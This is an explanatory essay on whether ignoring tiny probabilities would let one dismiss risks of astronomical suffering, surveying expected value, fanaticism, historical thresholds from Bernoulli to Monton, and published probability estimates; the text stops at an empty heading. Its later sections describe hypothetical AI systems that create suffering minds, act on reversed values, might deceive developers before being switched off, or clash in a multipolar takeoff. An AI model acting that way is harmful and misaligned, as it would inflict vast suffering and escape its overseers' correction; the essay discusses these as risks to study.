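# Would ignoring tiny probabilities rule out risks of astronomical suffering?

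## Expected value, astronomical suffering and the idea of ignoring small probabilities

Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks of futures that contain far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. People who work on s-risks often grant that the worst of these futures are improbable, but argue that the scale of the harm makes them worth attention anyway. A much older idea in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, is that outcomes below a certain probability deserve no weight at all, however bad they would be. Someone who accepts this could dismiss s-risks without disputing how terrible such futures would be. Whether that works depends partly on the numbers and partly on what exactly it means to ignore a probability.

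### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value. When the values are utilities, which measure how preferable each outcome is, the sum is called expected utility. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives in expectation, so B has the higher expected value even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

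Smaller probabilities are easier to write as powers of ten. 10⁶ is a one followed by six zeros, or a million, and 10⁻⁶ is one divided by that, or one in a million. To multiply powers of ten, we add their exponents. Kosonen's Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, so it saves 10⁻²⁶ × 10²⁷ = 10¹ lives in expectation, the same as Charity B. Written this way, the numbers can look closer together than they are, since 10⁻¹² is a million times smaller than 10⁻⁶. Coin tosses make the differences easier to picture. The chance of twenty tails in a row is roughly one in a million, as *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) notes. The chance of forty in a row is about one in a trillion, and 10⁻²⁶ is about the chance of 86 in a row.

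The same reasoning applies to harms. Suppose a fund can either spare a million people a year of agony each, which they would otherwise certainly suffer, or remove a one-in-a-trillion chance that 10²⁵ beings will each suffer such a year. The first option prevents 10⁶ years of agony. The second prevents 10⁻¹² × 10²⁵ = 10¹³ years in expectation, ten million times as much. Even if the remote danger were a million times less likely, removing it would still prevent ten times as much agony in expectation as helping the million people. An expected-value maximiser must therefore choose to remove the remote danger, even though doing so would almost certainly achieve nothing.

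One reason to accept the theory despite that result is that, over many gambles, the average result very probably ends up close to the expected value. But this defence fails when the probabilities are tiny. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows this with a story in which Satan offers humanity the same gamble every fifty years. Each loss means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, while a win would create so many happy planets that each gamble has a very high expected value. The chance of winning even once in 20 million rounds is extremely small, so maximising expected value almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture and no happy planets. The other main defence is that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms of consistency behaves as if maximising expected utility, so a critic of the theory has to say which axiom to give up.

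### What counts as astronomical suffering

The figure of 10²⁵ beings comes from the literature on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that produce suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. *S-risks*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a simpler threshold of vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. At that rate, it would take about 140 trillion years to reach 10²⁵ animals.

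Tobias Baumann's typology, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering. In an agential s-risk, someone intends the suffering. For example, one side in an escalating war might threaten a worst-case outcome to force the other to yield, and then carry out the threat. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of some other aim, as in factory farming today, and a civilisation spread across many planets could repeat that on a far larger scale. In a natural s-risk, no agent causes the suffering. Wild animals suffer from hunger, predators and disease, and life on other worlds might too.

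A future that contains an s-risk need not be bad on the whole. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, so that about one being in ten billion is unhappy. This is an s-risk in the broad sense, with more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, but many people would still consider that future very good overall. People often use "s-risk" more narrowly to mean a future so bad that human extinction would have been better, which is more clearly called a "worse-than-extinction outcome".

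The difference between the two senses matters for any argument that depends on probability, because a broad s-risk is much more likely. 80,000 Hours treats the two differently for this reason. Whether an outcome counts as an s-risk in the narrow sense also depends on ethics as well as facts. Someone who thinks enough happiness can outweigh any suffering will not count the future with 10³⁵ happy beings as worse than extinction. It may well count as worse on some forms of negative utilitarianism, which give preventing intense suffering priority over every other good. So two people could agree on every forecast and still give different probabilities for a worse-than-extinction outcome.

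### Fanaticism

The fund that focuses on a one-in-a-trillion danger is acting on what decision theorists call fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good or harm outweighs any modest certain one. For harms, Kosonen defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any finite harm, there is some greater harm such that facing it with that probability is worse than facing the lesser harm for certain.

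There is a good argument for the view, even though its name is an insult. Kosonen retells a case from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in which a devil visits someone with one year left to live. The devil offers a 0.999 probability of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999 × 0.999, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After some 50,000 trades, each of which looked like an improvement, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of the promised years, and dies. The same argument applies to suffering. If slightly less likely agony for vastly more people is always worse, then a long enough chain of such steps leads from a certain atrocity to an almost impossible one that ranks as worse. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that some step in the chain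 was wrong, or that "worse than" does not carry over from step to step.

Still, most people balk at this view. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that nobody can be fully certain that infinite value is out of reach, and that under minimal assumptions a fanatic must in practice prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Pascal's mugging raises the same problem with finite stakes. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to repay it by magic with, say, a thousand quadrillion happy days. The stranger can keep raising the promise, and for anyone whose credence in the story (degree of belief, stated as a probability) is above zero and stays fixed as the promise grows, some promise is large enough to make paying the better bet.

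One way to stop huge outcomes from dominating every decision is to cap the scale of value, so that beyond some point further suffering barely adds to the badness. The usual axioms of expected utility require such a cap. But a cap has ugly results when the outcomes involve astronomical suffering. Kosonen describes a choice between two coin flips. In the first, heads brings a great many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads brings vastly more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the smaller disaster is already near the floor of the scale, the extra lollipop can give the second flip the higher expected value. Someone who thinks that suffering matters in proportion to its amount will want to leave the values uncapped and look for the problem in how probabilities are treated.

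### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold, often called "de minimis" after the legal phrase, as zero when making decisions. The idea goes back to a problem that the Basel mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Bernoulli asked him to value a promise to roll a die until a six appears and pay one coin if it comes on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected payment is infinite, but anyone who paid a fortune for the promise would almost certainly lose money. In a letter of 20 February 1714, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Bernoulli wrote that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected".

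The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer later replaced the die with a coin and offered a rival explanation, that a sensible person gets hardly any more use out of 100 million coins than out of 20 million. Bernoulli replied in July 1728 that people who refuse to pay 20 coins for the game regard the big win as impossible and do not reason about millions at all. He also acknowledged a weakness in his own proposal, writing that the limits of these small probabilities "are not precise" and that it would be odd to neglect a chance of 1/100 but not one of 1/99.

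Bernoulli's attempted calculation has a second difficulty. He reasoned that someone who won't pay 20 coins to play treats every prize of 32 coins or more as impossible. Those prizes have a combined probability of 1/32, so he treated 1/32 as zero. But the 16-coin prize alone also has a probability of 1/32, so he excluded it too and valued the game at 2 coins. In a 1732 letter to his cousin Daniel, he kept the 16-coin prize and got 2½ coins. The half-coin difference is unimportant in itself, but it arises because he pooled the large prizes to find his cutoff and then applied it to a single prize.

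The modern statement of the view comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who named it Nicolausian discounting in Bernoulli's honour in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton holds that decision-makers should discount very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". That last clause is important for s-risks because people usually answer the objection that an s-risk is very unlikely by pointing to how many would suffer. Under Monton's rule, that answer has no force once the probability is below the threshold.

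In the fund example, a threshold of one in a billion excludes the one-in-a-trillion danger, so the million people get their help. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻¹⁵ brings the danger back at full weight, 10¹³ expected years of agony against 10⁶, and no threshold gives it partial weight. Nicholas Smith, another philosopher who defends discounting, doesn't go as far as Monton. He argues only that a rational person may ignore such probabilities, which would excuse people who neglect an s-risk without faulting those who work on it. Mitchell Barrington's list of proposals that endorse discounting runs from eighteenth-century mathematicians such as d'Alembert, Buffon and Condorcet to about a dozen philosophers of the past twenty years.

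### A test with three inputs

Deciding whether discounting small probabilities rules out s-risks requires a probability, a threshold, and a rule for which probability to compare with the threshold. The probability must be for a specific kind of outcome, because the broad and narrow senses of "s-risk" can give different answers. Proposed thresholds range from one in ten thousand to far below one in a trillion.

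Naive discounting ignores each outcome whose own probability is below a threshold, which can mean ignoring every possible outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random between −1 and some very large N. If N is a million, the player can lose at most a dollar and will win about half a million on average, so one should play. But each result has a probability of about one in a million, so naive discounting with a threshold of one in ten thousand ignores them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* makes the same point with a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of them always turns up. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, concludes that anyone who discounts needs a procedure for deciding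 which improbable outcomes to ignore.

Any scenario of astronomical suffering can also be made improbable enough to ignore by adding details, such as the century, the technology and the warring factions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that any one of many separate routes could lead to them. If a thousand independent routes each had a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one came about would be close to one in a thousand. A threshold of one in ten thousand would then rule out each route on its own but not the group. The reply holds to the extent that the routes are independent. If they all require, say, that civilisation spreads beyond Earth, the group can be no more probable than that spread.

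Some rules, such as tail discounting, pool outcomes automatically. Tail discounting ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes whose combined probability is below the threshold, so the very worst futures are counted or ignored together, however finely anyone describes them. Other rules apply the threshold to the probability that an act makes a difference, rather than to the probability of the outcome. Suppose an s-risk has a probability of one in a thousand, and a researcher's whole career would lower that by one in a billion. With a threshold of one in a million, the s-risk is far too likely to ignore. But the career's difference-making probability, the chance that it changes whether the outcome occurs, is a thousand times smaller than the threshold, so these rules would ignore it.

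## Where the threshold has been drawn, and on what grounds

The oldest proposal comes from a 1713 work by Jacob Bernoulli, the uncle of Nicolaus. He called a thing morally certain, meaning certain for practical purposes, if its probability was close enough to one, and morally impossible if its probability was equally close to zero. *External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) relates that he wanted magistrates to fix how close that must be, and that he gave 99/100 and 999/1000 as examples. By the second standard, a one-in-a-thousand chance would count as morally impossible. Judges need some level of doubt that they may disregard, because a court has to reach a verdict. But someone deciding what to do about a remote danger doesn't have to treat anything as settled, and later writers proposed lower thresholds for such decisions.

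### The risk of dying today

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set the threshold at one in ten thousand. In his 1777 essay, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he looked for a chance so small that it leaves sensible people unmoved. He reasoned that nothing affects people more than the fear of death, so if some chance of death frightens nobody, an equal chance of anything else shouldn't trouble them either. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Buffon thought that a healthy man of that age, mature in reason and experienced, has no fear of dying that day. He rounded the odds and concluded that any probability of one in ten thousand or less counts as zero, for hopes as well as fears.

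Buffon used the number mainly to argue against gambling, which he thought harmful, and to exclude the enormous prizes from the St. Petersburg game. In a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks, he wrote, the buyer of a single ticket has no hope at all. If the man insisted on buying a ticket every day, one could offer him an even bet that he would die before he won. The bet is roughly fair, since his daily chance of dying is about the same as his daily chance of winning. But the example also counts against Buffon, because a man who bought a ticket every day for thirty years would have about a two in three chance of winning, yet Buffon values each ticket at nothing.

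Buffon sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who liked the method better than the result. In a letter of March 1762, Bernoulli pointed out that the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear for their lives. A healthy man's chance of dying today is lower, so he suggested a threshold of one in 100,000. Buffon granted that the true odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than ten thousand to one, but he saw hardly any need to raise them to a hundred thousand and said the difference changed none of his main conclusions. That may be true for the St. Petersburg game, but a factor of ten can determine whether a remote catastrophe falls below the threshold and is ignored.

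Buffon also discussed a harder objection. If a friend leaves a large sum with us for safekeeping, we write a note about it the same day, as though we might die in the night. He answered that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that we write the note out of honesty and to reassure the owner, not because we fear death. Here he concedes a good deal, because the note would not reassure an owner who also considered our death that night impossible. And since s-risks are almost entirely risks to others, a 56-year-old's calm about his own chance of dying today is a poor guide to them.

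A simpler explanation of that calm is that a healthy man can do little, at a price he would accept, to reduce his chance of dying in the next 24 hours. If a one-penny pill removed that chance, many men would take the pill. They would be weighing the chance against the cost, as in an expected value calculation, without using a threshold.

The Marquis de Condorcet also used mortality tables, but he took the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's. Kosonen gives this difference as 1 in 144,768, which is about fourteen times lower than Buffon's threshold. Condorcet thought chances of that size could be ignored because the difference would worry nobody. One advantage of his threshold is that it measures an increase in risk, and most decisions raise or lower a risk that already exists. But the exact figure comes from a mortality table, and a table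 for another country or century would have given a different one.

### One in a million

Most people ignore small risks in everyday decisions. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2022) describes finding an ingredient missing while cooking and deciding whether to drive to the shops. He would consider the time and the possibility that the shops are closed, but would not seriously consider the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way. Risk managers formalize this habit by setting a threshold below which they may ignore a possible harm. Regulators commonly set it at one in a million. The figure usually refers to the risk to one exposed person, which some regulators measure as the chance of death in a year and others as the extra chance of cancer over a lifetime.

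The case for such a figure is mostly practical. An agency can't investigate every trace of every chemical, and a hazard that adds one in a million to someone's existing risks is rarely worth its time. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a single event that would affect everyone. If a million people each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, one of them dies on average. A one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 deaths in expectation, but either everyone dies or no one does. The same issue arose when physicists had to say whether experiments at a collider in Brookhaven, New York, could cause a global disaster. One objection to their reassurances was that their bounds on the probability weren't small given the scale of the catastrophe.

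Smith argues for a threshold on grounds unrelated to an agency's workload. Some people hold that no number of mild headaches could justify taking an innocent life. If every headache is equally bad, the only way to express this in expected utility theory is to give the death infinite negative utility. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so nobody could permissibly drive to the pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone. A threshold makes the drive permissible. The same problem faces anyone who gives preventing extreme suffering absolute priority over every other good. Without a threshold or some substitute for it, the remotest chance of such suffering would settle every decision they make. This is a good reason to want a threshold, but it doesn't determine where to set it. Smith says only that the threshold, *t*, is above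 zero and close to it.

People who work on preventing global catastrophes have objected to setting the threshold as high as one in a million, because careful people act on risks of that size all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off, although a pilot who skipped the planning once would almost certainly land safely. In an election with more than ten million voters, one person's chance of casting the deciding vote can be below one in a million, and it would be odd to call voting irrational for that reason alone. Astronomers look for large asteroids on course for Earth, although, by the figures Kosonen collects, one more than ten kilometres across hits the planet only about once in 1.5 million centuries.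 Their search has lowered the chance of such a collision in the next hundred years to about 1 in 150 million. If a collision has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the resulting risk of extinction is 1 in 15 billion.

A defender of thresholds can say that pilots train because of the pooled risk, since airlines fly millions of flights a year and an authority responsible for all of them faces a risk far above one in a million. In voting, the act is unlikely to matter, but the bad outcome, an incompetent government, may be quite likely. The search for asteroids is a stronger example, because there is only one Earth and the collision itself is improbable. Deciding whether the search is worth its cost requires comparing that cost with the harm it might prevent and the chance of preventing it, and a threshold of one in a million rules out the comparison. Anyone who thinks the comparison worth making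 has to put the threshold for catastrophes below one in a million, at least for a period as long as a century. The examples do not show whether it could be 10⁻¹⁰, or whether something different happens at 10⁻⁶⁰.

### Borel's scale and Monton's coin

The French mathematician Émile Borel also considered one in a million negligible, but only on what he called the human scale. In 1939, according to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, he added thresholds of 10⁻¹⁵ for the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the cosmic scale. A blog post on the origin of life, *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins* (2014), gives a second-hand version of John Stockwell's account of his reasoning. Borel based the human threshold on traffic deaths in Paris, where the average person had about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident on a given day and didn't stay at home because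 of it. Dividing that chance by a world population in the billions gives roughly the terrestrial threshold. For the cosmic one, he multiplied a billion observable stars by the 10²⁰ observations that people could make of them, and chose a probability well below 1 in 10²⁹.

Borel's thresholds fall as the number of occasions for the event rises. A one-in-a-million daily chance of a fatal accident is negligible for one Parisian, but in a city of several million it means several deaths a day. Borel could divide by the world's population because each person is a separate chance for the accident to happen. This reasoning does not justify dividing 10⁻⁶ by 10²⁵ to get a threshold of 10⁻³¹ for an s-risk with 10²⁵ possible victims. When a single event would make them all suffer, adding victims makes the event worse without making it more likely.

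Borel's main purpose was to connect probability with observation. The principle behind his scale, as stated in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024), is that events of high probability are practically certain. Without some such principle, no result could count against a probabilistic theory. A scientist can use an extremely low threshold for this. In 1930, Borel described probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ as universally negligible, a figure that *Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation* (2021) discusses in the context of quantum physics. But he also drew a practical conclusion, writing in a line from his 1943 book on probability, reprinted in the collection *Félix E Borel* (2019), that we must act as if sufficiently improbable events "were impossible". This doesn't follow from the scientific use. I can be practically certain that a lottery ticket will lose, and bet heavily on it,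 without having any reason to throw the ticket away.

Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, a little below Borel's terrestrial figure. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues for having a threshold on the grounds that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. This supports any threshold high enough to stop them taking those gambles. He based the specific number on coin tosses: Kosonen reports that he treats at least fifty tails in a row with a fair coin as having no chance of happening. The actual chance is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, which is slightly above his threshold, so someone who applied the threshold exactly could ignore fifty-one tails but not fifty. This matters little, because Monton offers the figure only as an approximation.

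He doesn't ask anyone else to adopt it either. He thinks the threshold is subjective within reason. Ignoring every outcome with a probability below one half would be irrational, and an astronomically small threshold would be unreasonable, but people may differ between those extremes. Someone with Buffon's threshold and someone with Monton's could therefore both be rational, although Buffon's is 200 billion times higher.

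### A day, a year or a century

People often quote several of these numbers without their unit of time. Buffon and Condorcet used the chance of dying within a day, and so did Borel for his human scale. If an event has probability *p* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately *n* × *p* when *n* × *p* is well below one. So one in a million per year is about one in 10,000 per century. The daily figures grow much more because a century has about 36,500 days.

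| Threshold | Period | Same hazard over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | day | 97% |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | day | 31% |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | day | 22% |
| Borel's human scale, 1 in 1,000,000 | day | 3.6% |
| Regulators, 1 in 1,000,000 | year | 0.01% |

Someone who applied Buffon's threshold day by day could ignore a catastrophe that was almost certain to happen within the century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about one in 200,000 a day, which is below the thresholds of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet. Kosonen divides the risk by the hour, giving the example of extinction by asteroid between one and two in the afternoon of 4 January 2055, and insists that no acceptable way of dividing up outcomes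 could lead us to ignore a risk of one in six. The same problem arises in road safety. On a rough estimate for Britain, crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. A pedestrian with Daniel Bernoulli's threshold could ignore that risk at every crossing, but someone who crossed one road a day this way for eighty years would have about a one in five chance of being seriously injured.

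A yearly figure can go wrong in the same way. An s-risk with a total probability of one in a thousand, spread evenly over a century, has a chance of 10⁻⁵ a year. That is ten times the regulators' yearly figure, so it counts. If the same risk is spread over 10,000 years, the chance is 10⁻⁷ a year, a tenth of the figure, so a regulator could ignore it. Yet the total probability and the severity of the suffering are the same in both cases.

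Yearly probabilities make sense for something like a factory, which produces both goods and risks every year and which the authorities can close if the risk grows. Nobody can shut down an irreversible s-risk once it has begun, so it is more reasonable to use its probability over the whole period in which it could begin. This makes s-risks harder to ignore, but the period can be too long to be useful. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance that persists for a billion years comes to 63%, and humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually, whatever anyone does. A sensible limit is the period that the decision at hand could affect. A treaty signed today might shape the next century, and conceivably much longer if its effects lock in, but most decisions have no foreseeable influence on the distant future.

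### Whether any number is arbitrary

Settling the period doesn't resolve Nicolaus Bernoulli's worry about neglecting a probability of 1/100 but not 1/99. Buffon's number depends on mortality in eighteenth-century France, Borel's on Paris traffic, and Monton's on how many tails in a row he considers a serious possibility. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, wrote in 1998 that there is usually no good theoretical reason to specify a very small probability as 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. He didn't think this counted against ignoring such probabilities, and he rejected the view that it is "an unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is extremely improbable.

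Kosonen reports a more serious version of the objection, from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, and value has no upper limit. Then for any finite good, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some greater good is better than getting the first for certain. Likewise, for any atrocity that is certain to happen, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of enough suffering is worse. This seems just as fanatical as acting on a slightly smaller chance, which the threshold forbids. Raising the threshold removes some of these choices, but it soon also excludes risks that seem worth attention, such as asteroids. So no threshold rules out every objectionable choice without also ruling out reasonable ones.

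The usual reply is that a boundary can be useful without being sharp. Borel compared it to a pile of wheat, in a passage reproduced on MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. Everyone agrees that one grain is not a pile and that a hundred million grains are, but it would be silly to put the boundary between 325,647 and 325,648 grains. If we treat the threshold like this, an s-risk with a one-in-a-thousand chance over the relevant period clearly counts, since it is well above every threshold from Buffon's down. One with a chance of 10⁻³⁰ is clearly negligible for Monton and for anyone with a higher threshold. But between Buffon's 10⁻⁴ and Monton's 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, two people could agree on the probability of an s-risk and still disagree about whether to ignore it, and they would have no way to settle the matter on Monton's view.

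Nicholas Smith's version lets the threshold depend on the decision, so someone could ignore a one-in-a-million chance when buying a raffle ticket but not when designing a reactor. This fits ordinary behaviour better than a single threshold does. But if higher stakes can lower the threshold, anyone told that an s-risk is too improbable to matter can again point to how many would suffer, which is the reply Monton's rule was meant to block. If higher stakes can't lower it, Smith's defenders need to say what else should change it. Cibinel (2023) argues that varying the threshold with context doesn't rescue discounting, because it leads either back to fanaticism or to cyclical preferences.

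The comparison with wheat also fails near the threshold, where it would be most useful. Taking one grain from a pile leaves almost the same pile, but if values are uncapped, a slight fall in probability across the threshold can take an s-risk from outweighing everything else a person cares about to having no weight at all. Making the threshold vague hides where this drop occurs without making it smaller, so it helps only when the probability of an s-risk is far from the threshold.

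## What probabilities have been given for astronomical suffering

Hardly anyone has given a numerical probability for an s-risk. Writers on s-risks usually compare them with human extinction, but they disagree about the comparison, partly because they use "s-risk" in different senses. The few numerical estimates are informal, and each covers only some of the ways an s-risk could happen. Combined with forecasts of extinction, they still allow a rough comparison with the thresholds.

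### Comparisons with extinction

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe s-risks and extinction as having "comparable severity and probability". Both were researchers at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. They distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that the suffering of that fraction exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they do so over the whole of history.

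The comparison with extinction therefore covers very different futures. If most of the probability of s-risks comes from futures in which only a minority suffers, s-risks could be about as likely as extinction even if outcomes worse than extinction are rare.

Sotala and Gloor don't give a numerical probability for their comparison. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala said it was "impossible to really give any probability estimates" because so much depends on one's assumptions, but that an s-risk seemed reasonably probable to him. He added that some people at his institute thought extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction. Sotala and Gloor write that there would be little reason to care about s-risks if they seemed exceedingly unlikely.

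In a 2017 talk, *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks*, Max Daniel, also of the Foundational Research Institute, argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. His main reason was that s-risks require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. An AI far more capable than humans might pursue some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and run simulations full of sentient minds to learn about manufacturing or predict what aliens might do. It might also use worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. In both scenarios, nobody intends the suffering. Daniel concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

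Part of that burden is easy to meet. To cause extinction, a powerful AI only has to be indifferent to human survival. To cause an s-risk of the kind Daniel describes, it must also create enormous numbers of minds that can suffer, and it must have no equally efficient way of doing the same work without suffering. Each condition lowers the probability, though none looks wildly improbable. Daniel may still be right that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction, but that phrase could mean half as likely or a tenth as likely.

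In its 2022 profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours guesses that worse-than-extinction outcomes are very unlikely, much less likely than human extinction, though it allows that the future may well contain vastly more suffering than the past. It adds that this is hard to know because so few people have studied the question. DiGiovanni, who argues for working on s-risks, also thinks the worst of them are much less likely than extinction. He mentions two general reasons to expect a low probability: there is no direct evidence for such outcomes, and most intelligent agents want things other than more suffering.

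Some of this disagreement comes from the two senses of "s-risk". Sotala and Gloor's comparison includes futures that are good on the whole, while the 80,000 Hours guess about very low probabilities excludes them. But Daniel presented s-risks as worse than extinction, so his disagreement with 80,000 Hours seems real.

We can turn comparisons like these into probabilities only if we know how likely extinction is. Aird (2020) collected published estimates in a database, and those for AI differ enormously. Toby Ord gave about 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) by 2120. Experts at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave 50% without stating a period. James Fodor, replying to Ord, gave 0.05% over a century, but only for one way AI could cause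 a catastrophe.

If s-risks are a tenth as likely as these catastrophes, their probability is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20,000. If they are a thousand times less likely, which seems a fair reading of "much lower", the range is 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2 million. On these comparisons, the probability of s-risks could be above or below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and the regulators' threshold of 1 in a million. But both ranges are far above Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Based on Fodor's figure, s-risks would have to be a trillion times less likely than the catastrophe he had in mind to reach that threshold.

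Most forecasters have had no reason to separate s-risks from other disasters. In a 2017 survey, AI experts gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, for which the survey's example was extinction. A future of astronomical suffering would also count as extremely bad, but we can't tell from the answers how much of the 5%, if any, the experts assigned to it.

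### The numbers people have stated

The most specific estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development. He gave it in an online discussion of a bug at OpenAI, which DiGiovanni also describes. OpenAI was training a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and the bug made the model produce as many of them as it could. A similar error in a far more powerful system might reverse its values. Most failed attempts to give an AI human values would leave it indifferent to suffering, but if developers taught a system exactly what people care about and accidentally reversed its goal, it would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

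Kokotajlo at first put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 1 in 3,000. Another participant pointed out that a system with reversed values would behave badly from the start of training, long before it knew enough to deceive anyone, and that its developers would turn it off, as OpenAI had done. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. He stayed worried, replying that the system might learn faster than expected or the people in charge might be grossly negligent.

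The other participant's own figure was lower. They gave less than a one in a million chance that a new system would kill everyone before anyone noticed, assuming developers did train it on a reversed objective. They would have gone even lower, but they thought very small probabilities are strange and call for care. This figure is for extinction, so it would apply to suffering only if the same early warning signs would prevent both.

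Kokotajlo did not specify a time period or an amount of suffering, so his estimate is hard to compare with others. It also covers just one route to an s-risk. If a reversed AI would cause astronomical suffering, his total probability for s-risks must be at least as high as this estimate. A probability of 1 in 30,000 is below Buffon's threshold, but three more independent routes with the same probability would bring the total to about 1 in 7,500, which is above it.

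Another informal guess is much higher. Its author thinks the main danger is conflict in a "multipolar takeoff", where several AI systems become extremely powerful at about the same time, and guesses that an s-risk is about a tenth as likely as such a takeoff. Someone who gives the takeoff a 20% chance would then give an s-risk a 2% chance. The author calls the one-tenth figure a wild guess and gives no calculation for it.

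At the other extreme, one calculation gives a probability of less than 10⁻⁶⁰ that an AI with a randomly chosen goal would want to simulate the minds of people alive today. It uses a Solomonoff prior, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit (a single 0 or 1) in the shortest computer program that describes it. If describing this goal takes 200 bits, its probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. That is below Monton's threshold and even below Borel's cosmic threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰.

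This number only applies to goals chosen at random. A random string of 184 bits has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ of spelling "The cat sat on the mat." in plain text, but people write that sentence fairly often because they don't choose bits at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either. They train it on human writing and on tasks that involve humans, so even goals that go wrong are much more likely to concern people than a random goal would be. The person who made the calculation also raised this objection and treated the overall probability as uncertain.

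One in a thousand is a natural round number for s-risks, but nobody appears to have given it as their own estimate. Someone asking online about the likelihood of s-risks gives "1 in a thousand" and "1 in a million" as examples of the kind of answer they want. Aird's database lists the figure twice, as Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe by 2120 from nuclear war and from climate change. We can use it as an illustration, but not as an estimate of s-risks. No public estimate of the total probability from 2026 or earlier seems firmer than these guesses.

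### Reasons to think the probability isn't negligible

The Center for Reducing Suffering says nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, but it would be unreasonable to treat it as negligible. Tobias Baumann takes the same position in his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, according to Rozas's (2023) review. The Center's four reasons concern technology, population, the number of routes to an s-risk and the familiarity of the mechanisms.

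#### Many routes

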